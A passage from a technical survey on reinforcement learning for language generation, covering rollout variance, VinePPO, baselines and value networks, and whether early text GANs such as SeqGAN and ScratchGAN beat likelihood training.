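The error in an update depends on which text the generator happened to write, how the rollouts from that text turned out, and how far the evaluator's scores are from those of an ideal evaluator $D^*$. For the action value of a single token, the last two can be written as a sum:

$$\hat{Q} - Q^* = \big(\hat{Q} - \mathbb{E}[D]\big) + \mathbb{E}[D - D^*]$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value the token would have under the ideal evaluator, and both expectations are over all possible completions. The bracketed term is the random error from sampling rollouts, which is zero on average and shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. The last term is the evaluator's average error on these completions. If the evaluator scores every text with a repeated "the" 0.3 too high, the estimate for "the cat the" will approach a value 0.3 too high as the number of rollouts grows.

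The size of the rollout error depends on how much the scores vary between completions. If their variance is $\sigma^2$ and the $N$ rollouts are independent, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The standard error is the square root of this, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. In the earlier example, the completions of "the cat sat" scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Their variance is about 0.087, which gives the mean of 0.60 a standard error of 0.147. The completions of "the cat the" scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and their mean of 0.20 has a standard error of only 0.041. The gap between the two means is 0.40, with a standard error of

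$$\sqrt{0.147^2 + 0.041^2} \approx 0.15$$

The gap is therefore 2.6 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance, although four scores are too few to measure a variance well. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from "sat". Giving "sat" six of the eight rollouts and "the" two would lower the standard error to 0.13.

One can also bound the error without knowing the variance. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026), which trains models to reason about space from images, uses Hoeffding's inequality for this. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the error of an average of $N$ rollouts is, with probability at least $1-\eta$, no larger than

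$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2N}}$$

With 95% probability, this bound guarantees an error below 0.34 from 16 rollouts, and guaranteeing an error below 0.05 takes 738. The bound usually overstates the error because it has to hold for every possible pattern of scores. It does not apply to rewards without an upper limit, such as MaliGAN's odds. In the example, the odds for "the cat sat" average 3.27 with a standard error of 1.96, which is 60% of the mean, compared with 25% for the plain scores.

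In the basic version of MaliGAN, Che and colleagues gave every token of a text the same weight, but for long texts they found it better to estimate each token's expected odds with rollouts.

### When more rollouts do not help

Even with perfect action values, an update based on one drawn token can be noisy. Let $u$ be the change in $z$ for "sat" before multiplying by the learning rate, and $y$ the token the generator drew. The variance of $u$ has two parts:

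$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[u \mid y]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(u \mid y)\big]$$

The left term comes from which token the generator drew, and only the right term falls as $N$ grows. In the example without a baseline, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.0117/$N$. The table gives the standard deviation of $u$, whose correct average is +0.10.

| Rollouts | No baseline | Baseline of 0.40 |
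|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0 |

Unlimited rollouts barely help without a baseline, and a single rollout with a baseline gives a steadier update than unlimited rollouts without one. The zero in the corner occurs only because the two tokens are equally likely. In general, a program needs rollouts plus either a baseline or more texts. *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes an early translation system that averaged several rollouts and subtracted a baseline. Its reward combined an evaluator's score with BLEU.

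The same computation could instead generate new sentences, 152 of them in the earlier example of a 20-token sentence with 16 rollouts per position. The rollouts divide one part of the variance by 16, while the new sentences divide both parts by about 150, so new sentences reduce the variance far more per generated token. However, the program must also compute a gradient for each new sentence, but not for each rollout, so which option runs faster depends on the hardware and software. *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation* (2018) argues that rollouts under a learned evaluator are precise only in very large numbers, which require a great deal of computation, and trains evaluators to score each step instead.

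Generating more texts per prompt brings limited gains. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) raised the number from 1 to 64 for six pairs of model and maths dataset. The share of test questions that the models answered correctly at the first attempt rose least for an OLMo model on MATH, from 0.19 to 0.23, and most for a Qwen model on GSM8K, from 0.48 to 0.65.

### Why single tokens are hard to grade

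The gap in the "cat" example is unusually large because one of the two words is plainly wrong. Most tokens in a long text change its expected reward very little, but the noise in a rollout estimate does not shrink in proportion.

Suppose a verifier marks each finished text 1 or 0, and a completion passes with probability $p$. The variance of a single result is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at even odds, where it is 0.25. With nine rollouts from each of two neighbouring prefixes, a token's advantage has a standard deviation of

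$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{9} + \frac{0.25}{9}} \approx 0.24$$

If a token raises the chance of passing from 0.50 to 0.52, estimates from nine rollouts per prefix will make it look harmful about 37% of the time. Another 19% or so of the time, the two prefixes will tie and the token will seem to make no difference. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimated difference to 0.02, the size of the effect, takes $2 \times 0.25 / 0.02^2 = 1{,}250$ rollouts per prefix. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that would mean generating more than 600 million extra tokens.

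Scoring whole steps instead of single tokens makes noise matter less, because the tokens' effects add up while the noise stays about the same. If ten tokens each raise the chance of passing by 0.02, the step they form has an advantage of 0.20. Errors also cancel between neighbouring steps, because an average that happens to be too high at their boundary gives the earlier step too much credit and the later step too little by the same amount. The noise falls as the outcome becomes clearer. When 95% of completions pass, the standard deviation of a difference with nine rollouts per prefix is 0.10.

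### The VinePPO experiments

Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO can train a language model well even with estimates this noisy. It keeps PPO's clipped update but estimates values from rollouts instead of a value network. Only the advantage calculation differs, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of better value estimates.

VinePPO's main experiments used nine rollouts at the start of each reasoning step. A step's advantage was the difference between the average rewards of rollouts from before and after that step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives a different formula, in which the advantage is the final reward of the text minus the value before the token. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) ran the VinePPO code with three rollouts per prefix and, like the original paper, describes rollouts from before and after each step.

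Both formulas are right on average, but the survey's is noisier because it uses the final reward of one text, which is in effect an average over a single rollout. At even odds and with nine rollouts, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25/9} \approx 0.53$, compared with 0.24 for the difference between averages.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two language models for mathematics, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on MATH and GSM8K. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. The smaller model's results improved when the number of rollouts per prefix rose from one to three, and again when it rose to nine, as expected if noise was limiting its learning. The paper's first version reported that VinePPO needed up to nine times fewer updates than PPO. If this figure comes from the same run as the threefold saving in time mentioned earlier,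 an update with rollouts took about three times as long as one with a value network.

The noise in each advantage, 0.24, is larger than the effect of most steps, but it is zero on average and differs from text to text. Averaged over 500 texts, it would be about 0.01. The generator can therefore learn that a type of mistake is bad without an accurate measurement of any one instance, provided the mistake recurs often enough.

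In a separate run of the same code, *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) found that VinePPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.5% to 53.2%. When training favored questions that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, for which the variance $p(1-p)$ is high, accuracy rose to 55.9% and reached the earlier best in 3.3 times fewer steps. High variance makes a question's estimates noisy, but it also indicates that the model can learn from the question.

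Neither version can learn from a question the model never solves, since every rollout scores 0. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* found that VinePPO made no progress on a graph search task where this happened. Adding easier examples to the training set did work.

VinePPO's reward was a check of the final answer, and only some of the method's benefits carry over to a learned evaluator. The variance formula holds for any score of a finished text, and graded scores are less noisy than pass-or-fail marks with the same mean. The scores of "the cat sat" have a variance of 0.087, while pass-or-fail marks with the same mean of 0.60 have a variance of 0.24, so the evaluator's average reaches the same precision with about a third as many rollouts. But even a precise average includes the evaluator's mistakes. Better estimates bring the generator closer to what its developers want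 if the answer check is always right, but with a learned evaluator they may only raise the generator's scores.

### Errors from feeding a prefix back

Rollouts also rely on the assumption that a model returns to the same internal state when a program feeds it the same text. A language model stores intermediate results for every token as it writes. A program that restarts from the text must recompute these results, often alongside a different batch of texts, and the rounding errors differ slightly. This can occasionally change which token the model chooses, and the rest of the completion may then be entirely different.

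*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measured how estimates of single tokens' contributions to success change when completions restart from the text instead of resuming from saved intermediate results. It counted how often the two methods gave a token credit of a different sign, treating zero as a separate case. Two runs that both resume from saved results also sometimes disagree, and the paper uses that rate as the baseline. With standard software, restarting from the text raised disagreement 14 to 28 percentage points above this baseline. When the cases to compare were chosen without using the restarted results, the excess was 7 to 21 points.

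These disagreements rarely turned helpful tokens into harmful ones (0.5% to 6.2% of cases, against up to 5.9% for the floor). Mostly, an estimate moved to or from exactly zero, which happens easily when a handful of pass-or-fail results can produce only a few distinct values. Disagreement was about as common when the model strongly preferred one token (33.6%) as when it was close to choosing another (34.2%). More completions did not steadily reduce the excess, which was larger with eight than with either of the other two numbers tested.

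The average bias was −0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.029 to +0.006. This does not threaten VinePPO's overall results, since its updates average over many steps and the sampling noise in each advantage is about twenty times larger. It matters more for a method that gives all the credit to one decisive token or segment. The excess disappeared with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that return the same result whatever else is in the batch. *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends that papers using rollouts also report the floor.

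### Choosing a better baseline

VinePPO pays for steadier updates with extra sampling. A well-chosen baseline achieves some of the same effect with the texts the program already has.

Let $g$ be the derivative of the log-probability of the drawn token and $R$ its reward. The update is $(R-b)\,g$. Its average does not depend on the baseline $b$, so the variance is lowest where $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2 g^2]$ is lowest. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

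$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2 R]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$$

This is an average reward in which tokens with large derivatives count for more. When the generator chooses "sat" nine times out of ten, $g$ is 0.1 for "sat" and −0.9 for "the". Multiplying the squares by the probabilities gives 0.009 and 0.081, so "the" gets nine tenths of the weight although it is rarer. The best baseline is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.24, which removed all the noise in the earlier example. Using the state value, 0.56, instead leaves a large error on the rare occasions when the generator draws "the" and the update is large.

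For a real generator, $g$ has billions of components, and calculating its size for each token would take far too long. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found a way around this. They proved that the weight of an update should be inversely related to the size of the gradient accumulated over the text, and they approximated that size from the generator's output probabilities. The final layer shows why the probabilities are informative. There, the squared length of the derivative for a drawn token $a$ is

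$$1 - 2G(a) + \sum_b G(b)^2$$

which is 0.02 for "sat" and 1.62 for "the". The program has already calculated everything in this expression while scoring the text.

With this baseline, groups of four texts performed as well as groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens on reasoning tasks with and without software tools. Li, Xu and colleagues agree with VinePPO that value networks are hard to train, but their results suggest that training can get much of the benefit of more sampling without the extra samples. Their method still does not directly measure which step changed the outcome.

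### What the group mean leaves out

GRPO also estimates its baseline from rollouts, but as *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out, the rollouts in a group all start from the bare prompt, so their mean reward estimates the value at the prompt and not at any later point in the text. This still improves on a single average over all prompts, which makes a good answer to a hard question look worse than a poor answer to an easy one.

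*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, argues that the group's average reward is a more accurate baseline than a value network, and also takes less compute. All the texts in a group answer the same question, so comparing them cancels out its difficulty, which a value network would have to estimate and could get wrong. This slightly overstates the case, because the group average is also an estimate. With eight pass-or-fail results at even odds, its standard error is 0.18. Still, subtracting the average of the other seven texts makes the variance of an advantage only one seventh larger than subtracting the exact expected reward would. With two texts per prompt, the variance doubles.

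Estimating a value for each prefix can remove noise that subtracting the group mean leaves in. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, but 95% of completions from a particular partial solution succeed. If the program subtracts 0.5 from the final reward of 0 or 1, every later token gets +0.5 or −0.5, although the outcome was almost settled before the model wrote it. Subtracting 0.95 instead lowers the average squared advantage of these tokens from 0.25 to 0.0475. Rollouts can supply the 0.95, and so can an accurate value network, also called a critic.

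### How wrong value networks are

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of PPO's value network. They ran 256 rollouts from each of a sample of prefixes and treated the averages as the true values. For a prefix with a 50% chance of success, such an average has a standard error of about 0.03. The network often rated hopeless prefixes as promising and promising ones as hopeless, and it was barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps. Its errors also tended to be larger later in a solution, where the text has less in common with text seen in training. Rollout estimates became more accurate there because the outcomes varied less.

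*Privy to the Foil* (2026) repeated this kind of test with the same number of rollouts and found a similar weakness in ordinary PPO. At the last position it examined, PPO's value network had a mean squared error of about 0.15, while a second network that received information hidden from the generator had an error of about 0.05. The gap was wider when the task was to pick the most promising of several prefixes. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the network with the extra information reached about 50%, and PPO's reached 15%.

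For rewards of 0 or 1, the mean squared error of an average of $N$ rollouts is at most 0.25/$N$. Even in the worst case, five rollouts are enough to match the improved network at that position, and two are enough to beat the ordinary network. With nine rollouts, the error is at most 0.028. These results support VinePPO on accuracy at a single prefix.

A token's advantage, however, depends on the change in value between prefixes. Rollouts from neighbouring prefixes are independent, so their errors add up when one estimate is subtracted from the other. But a value network that is 0.2 too high at one prefix is probably about 0.2 too high at the next, so the error cancels in the difference. A network can also draw on what it learned from earlier texts. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), for example, a network learned from 563,200 texts that a verifier had marked, which is more than the number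 of rollouts any program could run at each prefix.

*TPPO* (2026) checks the value network's predictions of changes in value as well as of the values themselves. It picks points at fixed fractions of the way through a response, samples completions from each, and averages their rewards. It then compares the change in this average between two points with the change in the network's predictions. When the only reward comes at the end and an advantage is that reward minus the predicted value, the advantage falls between two points by exactly as much as the prediction rises. A network that misses a decisive step will therefore give the tokens before and after it nearly the same credit. The averages are also estimates, and when two points are close together, sampling noise can hide the change in value between them.

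### The renewed case for value networks

Several 2026 papers argue that value networks failed on language models because developers trained them badly or gave them too little to work with.

*Le Critique* (2026) addresses the lack of information by giving its value network inputs that the generator doesn't have, such as a reference solution or the other texts in the group with their rewards. Judging a half-finished solution is much easier with the answer at hand. The advantage is the final reward minus the network's prediction, and it stays unbiased because none of the network's inputs depend on the token in question. A variant called Tether mixes the prediction with the group mean. *Le Critique* also argues against relying on large groups, because training has to wait until the slowest text in each group is finished.

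Other papers study how the network learns. *S3AC* (2026), which trained a value network for a model with 35 billion parameters, found that the newly added output layer, with only 2,048 parameters, accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient during the first ten updates. Clipping scales down the whole gradient when it is too large, so the rest of the network then gets almost no update. *S3AC* also compared a network pretrained on texts from models of different strengths with one pretrained only on texts from the starting model. The broader pretraining gave better predictions early on, faster learning and a higher final result. The gap in prediction accuracy narrowed as the second network adapted.

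*EVPO* (2026) measures the value network's explained variance during training and uses the network only when that figure is positive. Explained variance is 1 minus the variance of the prediction errors divided by the variance of the rewards. If the rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the errors 0.30, the explained variance is −0.2, and the network adds more noise than it removes. *EVPO* then subtracts the batch mean instead of the network's prediction.

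With these repairs, a value network can match group baselines. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, combined several of them. They limited predictions to the range of possible rewards, trained the network on final rewards instead of its own later predictions, did not standardise the advantages, and adjusted PPO's $\lambda$ to the length of the text. With one text per prompt, their method matched or beat a group-based one on maths problems, for models from 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also improved training on rewards from grading rubrics, which resemble a learned evaluator's scores more than answer checks do.

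A value network can also speed up training. In *SPPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a value network and one text per prompt reached its best performance much sooner than with RLOO or with GRPO, which used eight texts per prompt. Generating the groups of texts was the main bottleneck. A value network with 1.5 billion parameters worked as well as one with 7 billion and used less memory. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts values from the generator's own internal states, so it needs no separate language model to predict them.

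These results show that a better-trained value network can compete with a group mean, which conflicts with the conclusion drawn from VinePPO that value networks are unreliable for reasoning. They do not conflict with VinePPO's measurements, since *Privy to the Foil* confirmed that the ordinary network predicts poorly. Neither Qi and colleagues nor *SPPO* compared the networks with rollouts at every step, which would settle whether value networks are reliable for reasoning.

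The value network's errors do less harm when it serves only as a baseline. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) notes that most of the new methods still calculate final rewards at each training step. It proposes relying more heavily on the value network's estimates to improve the generator, but acknowledges that this requires an accurate network.

A value network is harder to keep accurate with a co-trained evaluator, because it learns to predict the scores of earlier evaluators, and each change to the evaluator makes some of that learning out of date. Rollouts avoid this lag because the current evaluator scores each completion. A frozen evaluator gives the value network a fixed target, as a verifier does, so the favourable results of 2026 should transfer more readily to that case.

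## Did the first systems beat ordinary likelihood training?

In the first papers, systems trained against a learned evaluator scored higher than systems trained on likelihood, but most of that lead disappeared once researchers also measured how varied the texts were. Nearly all the experiments date from 2016 to 2020, and most used recurrent networks far smaller than today's language models.

### Results on artificial text

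Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so nobody can measure exactly how closely a generator matches English. *SeqGAN* avoided this problem with the artificial data described earlier, written by a random network (the oracle) that can calculate the probability of any sequence. Each generator produced 100,000 sequences, and its score was their average negative log-likelihood per token:

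$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{oracle}} = -\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log G_{\text{oracle}}(y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})\Big]$$

A low score means the generator produces sequences that the oracle is likely to produce. Guo and colleagues later ran the same test on LeakGAN, adding a version with 40-token sequences.

| Training method | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 10.310 | – |
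| Likelihood | 9.038 | 10.411 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 | – |
| Policy gradient with BLEU as the reward | 8.946 | – |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 | 10.310 |
| LeakGAN | 7.038 | 7.191 |

SeqGAN's lead of 0.302 over likelihood training is per token, so over 20 tokens it makes a typical SeqGAN sequence about 400 times as probable under the oracle as a typical sequence from the likelihood-trained generator. SeqGAN also did better than the same kind of reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward, so on this measure a learned evaluator was a better reward than a fixed metric.

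At 40 tokens, SeqGAN's lead over likelihood training shrank to 0.10, while LeakGAN's grew from 2.0 to 3.2. LeakGAN's advantage over SeqGAN was also larger on longer sentences when Guo and colleagues trained both on news text. But these results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because LeakGAN alternates it with likelihood training. The version that *Texygen* tested ran five likelihood passes for every ten adversarial rounds. The likelihood baseline for long sequences may also have been weak. In *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (2023), likelihood training scored 9.84 at 40 tokens, more than half a point better than in LeakGAN's comparison.

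### The poem test

*SeqGAN* also reports a test with human readers. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged 20 poems from SeqGAN, 20 from a likelihood-trained generator and 20 by human poets. A poem scored 1 when an expert thought a human had written it and 0 otherwise. SeqGAN's poems averaged 0.536, the likelihood-trained generator's 0.417 and the human poets' 0.601.

SeqGAN thus closed almost two thirds of the gap between likelihood training and real poetry. But the experts accepted only six in ten of the real poems, so they evidently found it hard to tell real poems from generated ones. With only 20 poems from each source, a few unusually good or bad ones could also shift the average noticeably, however many experts read them.

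Other researchers did not always find better quality either. When Lu and colleagues trained both kinds of generator on news sentences, SeqGAN scored lower than likelihood training on BLEU-2, which counts matching pairs of words (0.724 versus 0.771).

### How a repetitive generator scores well

On SeqGAN's artificial test, a generator can get a better score than the oracle. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the references contain text A with probability 0.8 and text B with probability 0.2. A generator that matches these probabilities exactly has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50, while one that writes only A gets 0.22, which counts as better even though it never writes B.

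Human ratings can also miss a lack of variety. Semeniuta and colleagues point out that raters usually see one text at a time, so a generator that keeps repeating a few excellent sentences will get high marks. To imitate a generator that has lost variety, they drew real sentences from fewer and fewer topics, and BLEU did not detect the missing topics. Self-BLEU, which compares two batches of text from the same generator and is supposed to reveal repetition, did not detect them either.

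Real systems did lose variety. Lu and colleagues explain that REINFORCE keeps raising the probability of particular tokens that the evaluator scores highly, until the generator imitates only part of the reference texts. SeqGAN drifted towards short sequences, which are easier to write well. LeakGAN was more reliable on long texts but, in their experiments, lost variety in other ways.

Semeniuta and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods, described earlier, also included a recurrent network trained only with likelihood. They gave every method up to 100 trials to find good settings.

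| Training | Human rating (higher is better) | Prediction of real sentences (lower is better) | Distinct four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 3.37 | 80.3 | 43,500 |
| Evaluator, whole text | 3.49 | 94.6 | 34,900 |
| Evaluator, every prefix | 3.27 | 80.7 | 56,200 |
| Evaluator, rollouts | 2.78 | 106.6 | 38,200 |

Scoring whole texts produced slightly higher ratings than likelihood training, but the difference of 0.12 is smaller than the variation between runs. The loss of variety is much clearer. Semeniuta and colleagues selected settings with the Fréchet distance. A separate network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the distance measures how much the averages and spreads of these numbers differ between real and generated text. The best settings had the lowest learning rate for the adversarial phase, which in effect meant skipping that phase.

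Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, scored generators in bits per character, the average negative log-likelihood (in base 2) of each character of real text. Lower is better. On text from Wikipedia, SeqGAN's generator scored 1.85 after likelihood training and 1.99 after adversarial training, a difference that makes 100 characters of real text about 16,000 times less probable. The score kept getting worse as adversarial training went on. This measure favours likelihood training, which optimises it directly, and it does not measure the quality of the generator's writing. But it does show that the generator was moving away from much of the text it was supposed to imitate.

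### The temperature sweep

A likelihood-trained generator can also give up variety for quality, and it needs no further training to do so. When the program draws a token, it can first divide the numbers $z$ from the generator's final layer by a temperature $\mathcal{T}$:

$$G_{\mathcal{T}}(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/\mathcal{T}}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\mathcal{T}}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If "thank" has a probability of 0.6 and "good" 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 makes them 0.55 and 0.45. Low temperatures therefore produce safer and more repetitive text.

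This makes a comparison at a single temperature hard to interpret. If one generator writes better sentences and the other more varied ones, the first may only be behaving like the second at a lower temperature. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) proposed running each generator at many temperatures and plotting its quality against its diversity as a curve. If one generator's curve lies entirely on the better side of another's, it writes better text at any level of diversity.

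The likelihood-trained generators had the better curve on every metric in the paper. A developer who wanted cleaner sentences than likelihood training normally gives could, with almost no extra effort, lower the temperature and get a better result than the adversarial systems gave.

The metrics are open to some of the same objections as before. One pair was BLEU and self-BLEU. In another pair, one language model scored the generated text, and a second was trained on that text and then used to predict real text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that the language-model scores may favour likelihood-trained generators, because the scoring models were also trained by likelihood.

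### Measuring quality and diversity together

A single number can cover both properties if it compares whole distributions. One option is the Bhattacharyya distance between the references $\tau$ and the generator $\pi$:

$$-\log \sum_Y \sqrt{\tau(Y)\,\pi(Y)}$$

It is zero only when the two match exactly, and it grows both when the generator produces nonsense and when it omits good texts. A simpler measure adds the negative log-likelihood of the generated text under the oracle to that of the reference text under the generator. The table applies these measures to the example with texts A and B.

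| Generator's probabilities for A and B | Generated text under the oracle | References under the generator | Sum | Bhattacharyya distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 (exact match) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| 1, 0 | 0.22 | infinite | infinite | 0.112 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.053 |

The sum detects a generator that has dropped B completely, but a slightly too narrow generator still scores better on it than a perfect one. The Bhattacharyya distance does not have this flaw.

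*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) used the Bhattacharyya distance on artificial data. SeqGAN did better than likelihood training on quality alone, with a negative log-likelihood per sequence of 163.2 against 167.0 (lower is better). Likelihood training did better on the Bhattacharyya distance, with 7.1 against 10.1. Because the distance is a logarithm, the likelihood-trained generator's overlap with the oracle was about 20 times as large as SeqGAN's, but both overlaps were tiny (about 0.0008 and 0.00004, where 1 is a perfect match). On real captions and news, where the distance can't be calculated, likelihood training also came first in comparisons of short word sequence frequencies and sentence feature statistics.

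For sequences of 20 tokens, *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* reports a sum of 15.02 for likelihood training, 15.00 for SeqGAN and 15.01 for RankGAN, effectively a tie. The two parts of the sum show why. Likelihood training scored 9.05 for its own text under the oracle and 5.96 for the references under the generator. A perfect generator would score the same on both, so the gap fits Huszár's argument that likelihood training covers the references but also produces nonsense. RankGAN scored 8.42 and 7.14, so it wrote more plausible sequences but covered the references less well. The parts do not add up exactly because the paper reports the best sum reached during training. Since the sum favors narrow generators, a tie is, if anything, a poor result for the adversarial systems.

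Later adversarial systems did better, with RelGAN reaching 13.11 and the paper's own system 10.90. But both used more elaborate networks, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from training against an evaluator.

### ScratchGAN's answer

Early adversarial systems may have stayed close to likelihood-trained models because they started from them. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues argue that likelihood pre-training, followed by a short adversarial phase with small updates, confines the generator to solutions near its starting point. Their ScratchGAN instead starts from random parameters and uses no likelihood training.

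The frequent rewards described earlier give an untrained generator something to learn from. Large batches of generated sentences make the updates less noisy, and restrictions on the evaluator keep it from memorising the references. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues added these techniques one at a time to a system resembling SeqGAN without pre-training. The larger batches helped most. With all the techniques added, the Fréchet distance on news sentences fell from 0.084 to 0.015. In 50 repeated runs, the distance averaged 0.018, and no run collapsed into repetition.

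ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on the Fréchet distance, but much worse on perplexity, which roughly measures how many equally likely words the generator is choosing between at each step of a real text. Its perplexity was 154, against 42 for likelihood training and 5,725 for random guessing. Perplexity favours likelihood training in the same way as bits per character. However, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to choose their models, and Semeniuta and colleagues had found that their own version of it reacted only weakly when they swapped words around. One would expect these mixed results from sentences with the right subject matter but unreliable grammar. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues say that ScratchGAN trades local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

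ScratchGAN's results show that pre-training is not essential, though earlier results had suggested it might be. But ScratchGAN only roughly matched ordinary likelihood training, which is simpler and does not need a second network.

### ColdGANs and low-temperature sampling

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, blamed the way generators explore. At a sampling temperature of 1, a long text almost always contains at least one very improbable token. An evaluator trained on such texts learns to recognise their particular mistakes and gets little training on the generator's best texts. In their summarisation test, an evaluator trained at a temperature of 1 gave human summaries an average score of 0.79 and ordinary generated ones 0.23. But it gave 0.76 to summaries made by always taking the most probable token, which are close to what users would receive.

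ColdGANs therefore draw training texts at a low temperature and train the evaluator on the same texts. Importance sampling, which MaliGAN also uses, keeps the average update correct by weighting each text by its ordinary probability divided by its probability at the low temperature. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 draws "thank" 69% of the time instead of 60%, so its weight is 0.87. The rarer "good" has a weight of 1.3. Scialom and colleagues limit very large weights and correct for the bias this would cause. One version also mixes in nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens.

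The first systems started from two language models already trained by likelihood, T5-small (60 million parameters) and BART (400 million). One task was to write a question for a given answer, and the other was to summarise news articles.

| Model and training | Questions (BLEU-4) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, likelihood | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| T5-small, adversarial at temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 |
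| T5-small, adversarial at temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 |
| BART, likelihood | 22.68 | 40.90 |
| BART, adversarial at temperature 0.2 with nucleus sampling | 23.05 | 41.12 |

Ordinary adversarial training made T5-small worse, but with low-temperature sampling it improved the model slightly. Three English speakers also rated BART's questions from 1 to 5. The adversarial version scored 4.36 for fluency, against 3.80 for likelihood training and 3.66 for questions written by people. It scored about the same for relevance (4.45 against 4.43) and slightly lower for answerability (4.01 against 4.11). Training with the evaluator seems to have mainly improved fluency.

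Those two tasks hardly test variety, because the program keeps only one output for each input. Scialom and colleagues repeated the temperature sweep on news sentences written without a prompt. Training at a temperature of 0.3 beat likelihood training along the whole curve, which they believed no adversarial system had done before. The measures were again BLEU and self-BLEU, so the result is less secure than it sounds, but it is the most direct answer to *Language GANs Falling Short*.

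### Gains without an informative reward

An improvement after reinforcement learning does not necessarily come from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-English translation model with a policy gradient, completing sentences at random and using their BLEU scores as the reward. The model's BLEU score on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score rose to 30.72.

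Without a baseline, even a constant reward changes the generator. Suppose "sat" and "the" each have a probability of 0.5, the reward is always 1, and the learning rate is 1. The drawn token's logit $z$ rises by 0.5 and the other's falls by 0.5, so the drawn token's probability becomes 0.73. The two possible updates average to zero, but either one makes the generator's output less random.

In an experiment by Choshen and colleagues, training with the real reward lowered the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, from 3.45 to 2.82. They call this concentration of probability on fewer tokens the peakiness effect. It resembles lowering the temperature, and they suggest that it may also explain why adversarial systems seemed to improve. Another warning sign was that training stopped working when they subtracted a baseline that brought the average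 reward to zero, although a baseline normally helps.

Their simulations also showed how little a policy gradient can change in practice. They took token probabilities from a trained translation model and gave the highest reward to one token. After 50,000 updates, that token had become the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. When the real model's first choice was wrong, the correct token was outside its top three about half the time.

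Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the reward matters when the model has something new to learn, as when they adapted a model trained on one kind of text to another. On the kind of text their model already knew, reinforcement learning added at most about 0.5 BLEU, so there was little for a better reward to improve.

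| Training on the new kind of text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 22.62 |
| The same, with an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| Five samples per sentence, rewards compared | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on reference translations | 29.38 |

The constant reward made the model's probabilities more concentrated without improving its translations. Informative rewards improved the translations by up to 6.7 points, and the methods that could push the model away from bad translations did best. More concentrated probabilities therefore cannot explain every gain from reinforcement learning, but they remain a plausible explanation for small gains, such as SeqGAN's, in a generator that has already learned from the same references. Likelihood training still did better when reference translations were available.

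### What small models and weak evaluators can show

These experiments are good evidence that, in the systems of their time, adversarial training after likelihood training mostly improved quality by reducing variety. Lowering the sampling temperature did the same with less computation. ColdGANs are the main exception, but their gains were small.

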